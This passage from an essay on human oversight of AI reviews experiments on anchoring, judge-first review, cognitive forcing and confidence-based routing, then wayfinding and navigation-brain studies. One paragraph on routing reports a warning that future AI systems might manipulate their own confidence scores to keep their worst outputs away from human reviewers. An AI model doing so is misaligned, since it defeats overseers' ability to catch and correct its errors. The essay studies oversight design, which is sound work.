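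Reading evidence takes much longer than reading verdicts. Participants in the main experiment took about 30 minutes for eight claims, including the instructions and a questionnaire. At three minutes a claim, someone checking a report with 200 claims would need ten hours, while she could read 200 verdicts in a few minutes. Few organisations will pay for ten hours of checking on every report, so showing sources without a verdict makes most sense where a missed error would be serious.

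Good presentation can make checking easier. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies where the AI linked to outside pages, people opened only 10 to 28% of them. In their own experiment, the documents opened beside the claim, and about two-thirds of people read every one. However, the researchers had left out the names of the sources to avoid bias, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An overseer should therefore see the passage next to the claim, with its author's name.

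## The case for having people judge before the AI, or without it

Even when the AI supplies only source passages and no verdict, the overseer usually reads them before she has thought about the case herself. Supporters of the third view see this as the main problem. They argue that her independence depends less on the form of the AI's output than on when she sees it, or whether she sees it at all. If a radiologist has already written "probable bleed, left side" and the AI then reports "no bleed", she has a disagreement to look into. If she reads the AI's report first, she may never suspect a bleed.

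In a judge-first procedure, the radiologist records her own reading, sees the AI's, and then makes a final decision. Under routing, she never sees the AI's answer, and the hospital chooses between the two readings. Researchers often use the judge-first procedure to measure how much people rely on advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation and answered again.

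### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer someone sees. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured it in 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined the same 40 X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave each possible finding a confidence score and put a red flag on those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags alongside the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

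A finding scored at 61% gets a flag and one scored at 59% does not, though the two scores mean almost the same thing. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who made their own judgment first reported 25% and 40%. The flag itself therefore seems to have swayed the first group. Its effect was concentrated on less urgent findings. When flagged findings needed immediate care, the two groups reported them at nearly the same rate.

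People may follow an AI's advice even when they know it is unreliable. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback on their answers rated an assistant that gave false information only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This matters because an overseer who admits she doesn't know can ask a colleague or order another test. Both results are reasons to hold back the AI's answer instead of showing it with a warning.

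### Making people think first

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

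Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others worked with one of three forcing designs: they chose first and could then revise their choice, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button. Some also worked without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once made the same mistake 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With forcing, they made the AI's mistake 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's advice. None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment supports making people stop and think, but it doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two designs.

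Average accuracy at finding the ingredient was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since people caught more of the AI's errors, they must have made less use of its correct suggestions. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. The veterinary radiologists showed a similar pattern on findings that radiologists usually agree on, but there were only 19 radiologists, so the differences could be due to chance.

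| | AI right, output shown at once | AI right, forcing or judging first | AI wrong, output shown at once | AI wrong, forcing or judging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | about 72% | about 67% | 8% | 27% |
| X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |

The break-even calculation for direct answers also applies here. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right, so it raises average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and these effects stayed the same, forcing would lower average accuracy by nearly 4 points. It would still be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about five times as much harm as a lost correct answer.

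This experiment found mixed evidence for the common claim that forcing is unpopular. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but they were not significantly less willing to use them frequently. The forcing designs averaged 3.62 out of 5 on that question, against 3.78 for the designs that showed the suggestion at once. The more people liked and trusted a system, the fewer of its errors they caught. An organisation that chooses its review software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with the version that makes staff miss the most errors.

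With forcing, only people who enjoy effortful thinking caught significantly more of the AI's errors on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement.

Another natural point to make an overseer pause is when they review an AI agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before the final review, participants either answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither.

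People asked to look for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people asked to consider changes to a step. But participants given either set of questions, or both, did not do significantly better than those given none. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the questions about assumptions to lower accuracy than no questions. Participants rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, although the group given those questions accepted more faulty plans than any other group. All participants had seen the AI's plan and draft before answering any questions, which may partly explain why the questions had so little effect.

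### When people stick to their own answer

People who judge first can become anchored to their own judgment instead of the AI's. After seeing the AI's output, the veterinary radiologists who had judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or 5% of those on which they disagreed with it. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, so they probably rejected many good corrections. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), earlier studies also found that experts who judge first use AI advice less, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

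*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence before the software shows them the AI's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a wrong first estimate.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who answered first and could then consult ChatGPT got 66.7% right, compared with 48.8% for those who could consult it from the start and 33% for those without it. Those who answered first also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as those who had it from the start, perhaps because attempting the puzzles showed them that they needed help. But the researchers had prepared ChatGPT's answers, which were always correct, so the experiment did not test whether people catch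 errors, and a procedure that made people accept whatever the AI told them would also have scored well.

The order made less difference in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which 70 US doctors worked through written patient cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who assessed the case first scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the AI's opinion. The three-point gap between the groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

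Everett and colleagues also found a flaw in their second-opinion setup. Doctors who judged first pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48% of a sample of cases its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, the figure was 3%. Many of these second opinions therefore partly repeated the first. To avoid this, the AI should produce its answer before it receives the overseer's.

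### Judging first in breast cancer screening

Radiologists in Germany have used a judge-first procedure on a large scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently, and each could choose to use software with an AI "safety net". If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

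The software showed an alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, fewer than 1 in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They changed their minds about half the time, while the veterinary radiologists did so in only 5% of disagreements. One likely reason for the difference is that the alerts were rare and each pointed to a place on the scan that the radiologist could check.

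Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, after adjusting for which radiologists read the scans and how suspicious the AI rated them. The share of women called back for more tests did not rise. Radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the AI, so this was not a randomised trial.

Besides providing the safety net, the software tagged scans as "normal" before anyone read them if the AI found nothing suspicious, so on those scans the AI went first. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one that the AI had left unclassified. They still referred 8,032 women with tagged scans for a joint review, and 20 of those women had cancer. Radiologists who hadn't seen the tags may have flagged some of those 20, because for more than half the women in the AI group only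 one of the two radiologists was using the AI software.

### How routing works

Routing goes further than judging first, since people who never see the AI's answer cannot anchor on it. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people settled only the sentences where the AI was least confident, worked in four steps:

1. The AI checked each sentence 50 times. Each time it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a rating.
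2. A program discarded any output in the wrong format. The most common rating among the rest became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 31 of 50 valid outputs agreed, the confidence was 62%.
3. People rated the sentences without seeing anything from the AI, and the majority's rating became the human answer.
4. The researchers used the human answer where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's answer everywhere else.

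The table splits the results for the whole set at that cut-off. The researchers reported the figures for the 280 low-confidence sentences, and the other figures follow from the overall accuracies of the AI and the human majority.

| | AI's confidence above 62% (1,638 sentences) | AI's confidence 62% or lower (280 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | about 92% | 60.5% |
| Human majority | about 82% | 71.3% |

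Routing works here because sentences that are hard for the AI are only somewhat harder for people. From the left column to the right, the AI's accuracy falls by more than 30 points and people's by about 11. On the 280 sentences, people gave about 200 correct answers and the AI about 169. Those 30 or so extra correct answers raise accuracy over the whole set by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Routing also beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs below 74%, so the result does not depend on one particular cut-off. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised raters, routing reached 90.3%.

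### Why routing often adds little

Shi and colleagues tested routing on a wider range of oversight tasks, including spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception. Across 3,957 questions, the AI was right 65.3% of the time, and the most common answer among three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a system that always picked the right answer when either had it would raise accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%.

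The room for improvement depends on how much people's errors overlap with the AI's. If the errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions that the AI got wrong, or 21.7% of all questions. The real figures were much lower because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Even so, people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so unaided people could add more than a second AI.

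In practice, the routing methods captured almost none of this potential. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, statistical adjustment and human-AI pairing, half of them with unaided people. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which inflates the results. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points lower than the people or the AI, whichever did better without routing.

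Routing questions to people can also introduce errors. On 15.5% of the questions, the AI was right and the people were wrong. With numbers like these, using the human answer on randomly chosen questions would lower accuracy. A router raises accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

A confidence score helps a router choose between questions only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A well-calibrated score may not meet this condition. Calibration means that answers given with 65% confidence are right 65% of the time. An AI that reported 65% confidence on every question and was right on 65% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be the same for right and wrong answers.

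To measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, researchers can pick one of each at random and count how often the right one has the higher score. With useless scores, this would happen 50% of the time. In the data from Shi and colleagues, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters separated the answers less well, at 64%. Adjusting the scores improved their calibration but did not reliably improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

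Even with a good confidence score, sending questions to people helps only if they answer those questions better than the AI does. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on questions ranging from reading comprehension to very difficult academic problems. Routing raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. On a set of questions where the AI was least confident, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people only 28.4%. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so specialists might have done better. Jain and colleagues also recruited online, but they asked people to check facts on the web, which an ordinary person can often do with enough time.

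Under this kind of routing, the AI's confident mistakes never reach a person, which is a more serious problem for oversight. Shi and colleagues suggest testing judge-first procedures on these cases. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI systems might learn to sabotage the rating process. A system that could influence its own confidence score could keep its worst outputs away from human reviewers.

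People can also guess something about the AI's answer from being given the case. If a hospital sends radiologists only the scans that the AI flags as suspicious, they will soon learn to expect cancer. The screening design in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reduces this problem by sending them both suspicious and uncertain scans without revealing which are which. Adding some scans that the AI confidently rated as normal would hide its answer better and let radiologists catch some of its confident mistakes.

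The cut-off also needs checking over time. When researchers tried Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, they had to reset its cut-off because the new scans differed from the earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### What independent judgement costs

How much time judging first adds depends on what the overseer would otherwise do. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who had the AI from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions raised the first figure to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the other group. That is a modest increase for people who would have read the case carefully anyway, but a reviewer who would otherwise approve the AI's verdict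 at a glance would have to do nearly the whole job.

Routing takes less staff time because people judge only the cases routed to them. An organisation could route most cases but have people judge first on those where an error would be serious, plus a random sample of the rest. By recording these first judgements, it could also measure how accurate its staff are without the AI, and how often the AI's advice leads them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

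Both procedures require people who can still do the task. Forcing someone to think first won't help if she can't work out an answer. Routing also takes away practice on easy cases, so a new radiologist may see mostly difficult scans and have little chance to learn what an ordinary one looks like.

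## What wayfinding experiments show about maps and step-by-step directions

Overseers learn much of what they know on the job. If they work with an AI tool, what they learn may depend on whether the tool gives them conclusions or shows them the situation. Psychologists and geographers have tested a version of this idea with people finding their way around towns, campuses and buildings. Wayfinding is useful for testing this because researchers can compare where someone thinks a landmark is with where it is.

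The tests measure different kinds of knowledge. Retracing a route without help takes route knowledge. Pointing to a place that is out of sight, finding a shortcut, and marking places on a blank map all take survey knowledge. Drawing a route falls between the two, since a person can draw all the turns in the right order without knowing how far apart they are. Researchers score pointing by the error in degrees. A perfect answer scores 0°, and random guesses average 90°.

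### Early tests against paper maps

By the early 2000s, many people had written about whether satnavs would stop drivers from learning their way around, but few had run experiments. Burnett and Lee (2005), in *The Effect of Vehicle Navigation Systems on the Formation of Cognitive Maps*, found faults in those experiments. Participants had watched videos of a route instead of driving it, and researchers had repeatedly tested them on the area, which gave them a reason to learn it that ordinary drivers don't have.

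Burnett and Lee used a driving simulator to compare people who studied a map with people who followed voice guidance. The guided drivers formed a poorer cognitive map of the area. Burnett and Lee describe their data as preliminary, and the comparison is weakened by the fact that drivers who study a map before setting off are trying to memorise the route, while drivers with voice guidance don't need to.

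In a 2008 outdoor study by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, some participants found their way with a GPS device and others with a paper map. A third group, the direct-experience group, followed an experimenter along the route and then walked it with no aid. According to Meneghetti and Pazzaglia (2021), in *Navigating in Virtual Environments*, the GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than either of the other groups. They also did worse than the direct-experience group in later tests of wayfinding and map drawing.

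Whether the GPS users learned less than the map users is not so clear. Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking GPS navigation*, describe them as behind both groups in their grasp of how the routes fitted together, but Meneghetti and Pazzaglia mention only the gap with direct experience. The map users seem to have learned about as much as the direct-experience group. They walked more slowly, though, and made more errors on the way, as Stites, Matzen and Gastelum (2020) note in *Where are we going and where have we been?*

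This study didn't really compare directions with maps, though it is often cited as evidence against directions. The GPS device also displayed a map, although only a partial one centred on the user. The people who did best had followed an experimenter, who in effect gave them every turn. They may have done well because they had already walked the route once.

According to the British Psychological Society's summary, Ishikawa and colleagues had other explanations for the GPS users' poor results. The participants were not used to the device, its screen was often too small to show both their position and their destination, and its constant updates encouraged them to look down instead of around. Most people now know their phones well, so unfamiliarity is probably less of a problem.

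An experiment by Parush and Berman, which Meneghetti and Pazzaglia also describe, is a cleaner test. Some people had a list of steps to their target and others had a map. At first, the people with the list were faster and took fewer steps. But the people with the map learned more, and when the researchers took away both aids, they found their way better and were better at pointing.

### Changing what the display shows

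In later experiments, Stefan Münzer and colleagues had people use mobile navigation systems that displayed different kinds of information. According to Stites and colleagues, displays that showed the layout helped people learn it but made them worse at finding their way. Displays that emphasised the route had the opposite effects. People's sense of direction also made a large difference to both layout knowledge and wayfinding.

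Löwen, Krukar and Schwering gave people maps that emphasised either local features, such as landmarks along the route, or global ones, such as city or district boundaries. Local features improved people's route knowledge but not their survey knowledge, and global features did the reverse. So whether a map teaches the layout depends on what it emphasises, and one that highlights the church at each corner may teach much the same thing as a list of turns.

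Directions can also include some of the layout, as "Turn right, towards the river" does. In a study that Meneghetti and Pazzaglia describe, Krukar and colleagues asked people to learn a path through a city from one of three kinds of instruction: step-by-step directions, directions that grouped the steps into longer stretches, or directions that related the route to the wider surroundings. People who were given the last kind along with a map remembered landmarks better and drew better maps.

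Meneghetti and Pazzaglia had 90 people learn a path through a virtual town as if they were driving. A third of them first saw a map, a third read a description of the layout, and the rest had no preparation. All three groups retraced the path equally well, but the map group was better at pointing and at drawing the path than the group with no preparation. Testing only retracing would not have shown this benefit of the map.

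The benefit of a map also depends on who is reading it. Stites and colleagues tested this with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors have to learn a plant's layout while their hosts lead them through it, and they usually can't bring in electronic devices. The researchers led 120 employees of a US national laboratory along a 200-metre loop through a former nuclear facility and pointed out eight objects on the way. Some participants had no map. The others studied one for five minutes beforehand, and most of them also carried it on the walk.

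Averaged over everyone, the maps made no difference. But among people who rated their own sense of direction as good, studying a simple floor plan cut the average pointing error from 43° to 23°. Studying a detailed blueprint hardly helped them, cutting it only to 39°. People with a poor sense of direction gained nothing from the simple plan. They averaged 34° without a map and 41° after studying the plan, though that difference could be due to chance.

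Some of the airline pilots in the flight-planning experiments had similar trouble with their wind charts. An organisation that gives its overseers evidence instead of verdicts may therefore help the most able of them but do little for the rest.

A display can also help people use what they have already learned. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Redesigning navigational aids using virtual global landmarks to improve spatial knowledge retrieval*, had 27 students explore a virtual park along a set route and then find their way to places in it. On some trials, the students could always see the outline of a distant landmark, even behind trees. On those trials they walked an average of 23.5 metres, compared with 33.6 metres on the others, and their pointing errors were about a quarter smaller. The outline showed them which way they were facing but not where to go. But it stayed on during the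 test, so the experiment does not show what people would have known without it.

### Giving the walker something to do

A person using any of these aids may do more or less of the work. In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) varied how much the app did for the walker. Everyone had the same street map with a route drawn on it and no turn instructions. The 64 participants, mostly first-year students, followed an 800-metre route with six turns through an unfamiliar part of Zurich.

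For half the participants, the app vibrated near three landmarks and displayed a description of each. The other half had to pick three places themselves and type a description of each. Within each half, some people could always see their position on the map, while others had to press a button to see it for ten seconds.

At the end of the route, the researchers asked everyone to imagine that they had lost their keys on the way and that their phone battery was dead. Participants then had to walk back along the same route from memory. They had known there would be a second task, but not what it was. The table gives the number in each group who got back without a wrong turn.

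| | Position always visible | Position visible on request |
|---|---|---|
| Walker chose and described landmarks | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| App pointed out landmarks | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

On the way out, nobody took a wrong turn, and the groups took about the same time, even though those who typed descriptions had to stop to do it. So at least on this short walk, people could learn more without arriving later.

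The number of errors on the way back differed significantly across the four groups, but each group had 16 people, so the size of the differences is uncertain. Writing a description of a place is also a good way to memorise it, so the exercise may have worked as a memory aid rather than by making people more involved in finding their way.

The review *Smartphones and Cognition* (Wilmer, Sherman and Chein, 2017) lists an earlier study in which people learned more when they had to request their position. But in Zurich, the group that had a position button and no other task learned the least. They typically pressed it 14 times, while the group that also had to describe landmarks pressed it three times. Brügger and colleagues suggest that the button drew the first group's attention to the screen. This is a useful warning for designers, because a reviewer who keeps clicking "show more detail" may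 likewise be paying attention to the software instead of the case.

Clemenson and colleagues sent 53 people on a scavenger hunt for five places on Microsoft's campus, using an app that Microsoft had designed for people with impaired sight. Half heard a continuous sound through headphones that seemed to come from the direction of the next place, and they chose their own route towards it. The others followed turn-by-turn directions that an experimenter read aloud. Neither group could see a map.

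Twenty-four participants were interns who had been on the campus for less than three weeks, and the other 29 were employees who had been there for at least six months. After the hunt, everyone pointed to the five places, first from where they had started and then from a new spot, and marked them on an outline map. The table gives the average errors.

| | Newcomers, spoken turns | Newcomers, sound beacon | Employees, spoken turns | Employees, sound beacon |
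|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Marking places on a map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |

The newcomers got most of the benefit. On the map, those who had followed the beacon did at least as well as employees who had worked there for months. All the groups walked about 2.3 kilometres, but Clemenson and colleagues do not report how long they took. The groups were small, with 53 people in total, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 80. A comparison of how much newcomers' pointing improved from before the hunt to after it fell just short of statistical significance.

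Leaving walkers to choose their own route may disadvantage some more than others. In Takahashi and Ishikawa's *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation*, people with a poor sense of direction tended to walk farther when their phone showed only an arrow towards the destination.

### A week of simulated commuting

All of these people used an aid for about an hour at most. In the talk *Over-reliance and deskilling*, the designer Christopher Noessel describes a small experiment at IBM that ran for a working week. Fifteen volunteers made a simulated commute through Seattle, built from street photographs, by clicking a direction at each of 12 junctions. From Monday to Thursday, a phone on the screen showed a map with a blue line to follow. On Friday, the researchers told them that the phone had not charged overnight.

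Noessel reports that confidence then fell by 48%. He inferred confidence from how long people took to choose a direction, so the figure does not measure accuracy. People made some errors on Friday, but he doesn't say how many. Some slowing was inevitable, because on Friday they had to remember the way, while on Thursday they only had to click where the line went.

Another 15 people had the blue line for only two days. For the next two, the phone gave them a goal, such as the next motorway, and told them after each choice whether they had gone wrong or taken a slower road. On Friday, they chose faster without the phone than they had on Thursday with it. Noessel takes this as a sign that they had learned the route. They may well have, but he also says that checking the phone slowed them down on Thursday, which would make Friday look better. The error counts for both groups on Friday would be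 more informative.

Still, the second design is interesting for oversight because people choose before they hear from the system, as in a judge-first procedure. A company could try giving its reviewers feedback on their own decisions for part of the week, instead of a verdict on every case.

### A large test that found no difference

The best evidence that directions do little harm comes from *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed walks by 195 students in Melbourne, more participants than the Zurich and Microsoft experiments had combined. Each student followed a route of about 1.5 kilometres with Google Maps. One group used its turn-by-turn mode, and the other used the route preview, which shows the whole route on a map without instructions. A fellow student walked behind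 and counted wrong turns and glances at the phone. Afterwards, the walkers sketched the route.

| | Turn-by-turn | Route preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of navigation errors | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Average number of glances at the phone | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Turns drawn correctly | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Direction changes drawn correctly | 81.5% | 84.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that they had enough participants to detect a large effect but would need 368 to detect a medium one. But if the two groups were about the same size, the figures for turns are consistent with the preview being anywhere from about 6 percentage points better to about 4 points worse, and not with a much larger difference either way. On these routes, people who used the turn-by-turn mode remembered the turns about as well as people who didn't.

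The preview group made no more errors than the other group and looked at their phones no more often. This result also suggests that people can walk efficiently without instructions.

The experiment shows less about maps, because both groups had one. The turn-by-turn mode also draws the route on a map, which it rotates to match the direction of travel, so Savino and colleagues compared a map with a map plus instructions. Clemenson and colleagues gave their participants instructions with no map, which may be why they found a difference.

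The sketching test was also fairly easy. The typical walker in both groups drew 87.5% of the turns correctly, which left little room for one group to do better. And the test measured memory of a route people had just walked, not knowledge of the area around it. Nearly a third of the students said they already knew the area, but familiarity had almost no relationship with how well people drew the route, so the test probably didn't measure much survey knowledge. Asking people to point to the campus from the end of the walk would have measured that better.

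Savino and colleagues also surveyed 222 Americans who use navigation apps on foot. In familiar areas, 76% preferred the route preview, but in unfamiliar areas 70% preferred turn-by-turn directions. People therefore tend to choose turn-by-turn directions where they have the most to learn. The same could happen in oversight if new reviewers, who feel least sure of themselves, are the most likely to ask the AI for a verdict.

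### Three explanations for what people learn

Researchers have offered three explanations for why some navigation aids teach people less than others. The aid may leave out the layout, draw attention away from the surroundings, or make the decisions and so give the person no reason to think about where things are. These explanations call for different remedies in AI oversight. If missing information is the problem, designers should add an overview. If attention is the problem, an overview could make it worse by adding more to look at. If the problem is that the aid makes the decisions, overseers need to make some of them themselves, whatever the screen displays.

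Most of the experiments changed more than one of these at once.

| Experiment | Information | Attention | Decisions | Did learning differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löwen and colleagues | Maps emphasised different features | Probably similar | Similar | Yes, in line with what the map emphasised |
| Brügger and colleagues | Same map and route line | Alerts, typing or button presses | Route fixed, but some people chose landmarks | Yes |
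| Clemenson and colleagues | Direction of the goal, or the next turn | Sound in both groups | Walker or experimenter chose the turns | Yes, mainly for newcomers |
| Savino and colleagues | Map in both groups, instructions in one | Same number of glances | Route fixed in both groups | No clear difference |

The evidence that information has an effect is the most direct. In the experiment by Löwen and colleagues, what the map emphasized changed what people learned. In Meneghetti and Pazzaglia's experiment, everyone took the same path, and seeing a map beforehand improved people's pointing.

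In a study by Stites and colleagues, an experimenter led all the participants through a building, so nobody chose the route. Afterwards, participants looked at photographs of objects and said whether they had seen each one. For objects that nobody had pointed out, people who had carried the simple plan took an average of 4.2 seconds to answer correctly, compared with 2.5 seconds for people with no map. Reading the plan may have left those who carried it less attention for the building.

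The evidence is not strong, though. People with the plan recognised about as many of these objects as people without one. Those who had studied the plan but left it behind took 3.3 seconds, which did not differ significantly from the time for either of the other groups. Eye-tracking could have tested this more directly in Zurich, but Brügger and colleagues had usable recordings from only 26 of their 64 participants and saw no clear differences between the versions of the app.

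Stites and colleagues cite a review by Chrastil and Warren, which found that people learn less about a place when someone leads them through it than when they control their own movement. The beacon experiment seems to support this, but it can't separate the effect of making decisions from the effect of the information in the sound. People using the beacon constantly heard which way the next place was, and the researchers later tested them on the directions of those places. A third group that heard the beacon while following spoken turns would have shown how much of the benefit came from the sound alone.

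Two other results suggest that people don't need to choose the turns to learn a route. In Zurich, everyone followed the same line on the map, and people still learned more when they had to choose and describe landmarks. In the study by Ishikawa and colleagues, people who had followed an experimenter remembered the routes better than GPS users did. Learning seems to depend on doing something that makes people take in their surroundings, such as choosing a route or describing a landmark.

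If the same holds for overseers, a good overview on the screen may not be enough. A content reviewer could read a page of evidence, click "next" and remember as little as a walker who follows a blue line. The system could ask her to note which piece of evidence settled the case, a small task comparable to typing a description of a landmark. The Zurich result makes this worth testing, but an exercise that helped people remember streets may not help them remember insurance claims.

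### Noticing a wrong instruction

These experiments mostly measure what people remember about a place after a correct aid has guided them through it. They seldom test whether people notice when the aid is wrong, which matters most for oversight. A person who can point to the station within 20° seems more likely to question an instruction that leads away from it, but she might still follow it because she trusts the device more than herself.

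The nuclear-facility experiment came closest to testing this. The simple floor plan was out of date in several places, and the route passed through a spot where the plan still showed a wall. Stites and colleagues had told participants that the map might not match the building and that they would have to report any differences. When asked at the end to mark the differences on a plan, only 37 of the 120 participants reported the missing wall. Having a map, or a better one, did not significantly affect whether they reported it.

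This result suggests that showing people the situation may not be enough for them to catch errors. The participants knew errors were possible and walked through one of them. But they had only a few minutes in the building and were also trying to learn eight objects and the layout. Some may have noticed the missing wall and then forgotten it by the end of the session.

Clemenson and colleagues mention a more serious case from field research among Inuit hunters in northern Canada. Older hunters could find their way across the tundra with few landmarks. Younger hunters came to depend on GPS, which did not help them with extreme weather and other hazards, and serious accidents and deaths increased. Clemenson and colleagues give no figures, and other things may also have changed. The case suggests that an aid can give correct directions to a destination while leaving out something the traveller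 needs to know on the way.

A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers could have one group learn a town with spoken directions and another with a map, over several trips. They could then give both groups the same spoken directions to a place they know, including one wrong turn, and count how many people refuse to take it. Giving the same directions to a third group that had never visited the town would show how many people object to a strange instruction without local knowledge. The flight-planning study, in which the computer suggested a poor route between storms, did something similar with pilots, but it tested how they used a suggestion rather than what they had learned from earlier flights.

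The choice of wrong turn would matter too. Someone who knows the station is on her side of the river will probably object if the directions take her over a bridge. But if the directions stop one street short of the right address, knowing the town's layout won't help her unless she also knows that street.

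## What brain studies of navigators show

Wayfinding experiments measure what people remember after using a navigation aid, but they reveal less about what people were thinking along the way. Two people can arrive together even though one worked out the route and the other only followed instructions. Neuroscientists have used brain scans to look for that difference. Other researchers have asked whether following a satnav for years weakens people's ability to find their own way. If it does, organisations should hesitate before giving overseers an AI's verdicts for years.

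### Layout memory and learned responses

Two structures deep in the brain matter most here. The hippocampus supports memory, including memory of how places relate to each other. *SPACE*, a paper on a digital navigation tool for assessing older adults, describes evidence that the hippocampus encodes spatial information as flexible cognitive maps. The caudate nucleus supports habits, such as riding a bicycle, by linking a cue to a response without needing an overall picture of the situation.

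Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, describe two ways of finding a route, one that depends on the hippocampus and one that depends on the caudate nucleus. A commuter using the first might know that her office lies between the station and the river, while a commuter using the second might know only to turn left at the church. This roughly matches the distinction between survey knowledge and route knowledge. The review *Research status of visuospatial dysfunction and spatial navigation* likewise links wayfinding to the hippocampus and route learning largely to the caudate nucleus.

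Some of the evidence for two separate systems comes from studies of brain damage. Damage to the hippocampal circuit impairs memory for layout but spares the ability to learn responses to cues, while damage to the caudate circuit impairs that learning but spares memory for layout. In several studies, damage to the hippocampal circuit made cue-and-response learning easier, which suggests that the two systems compete.

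Following a satnav resembles cue-and-response learning. "Turn left in 200 metres" is the cue, the turn is the response, and the driver doesn't need to know where in the town she is. The comparison is inexact because the driver gets every cue from the device and may learn nothing. A commuter who has learned her route as a habit can still get to work when her phone is dead.

### Choosing the way through Soho

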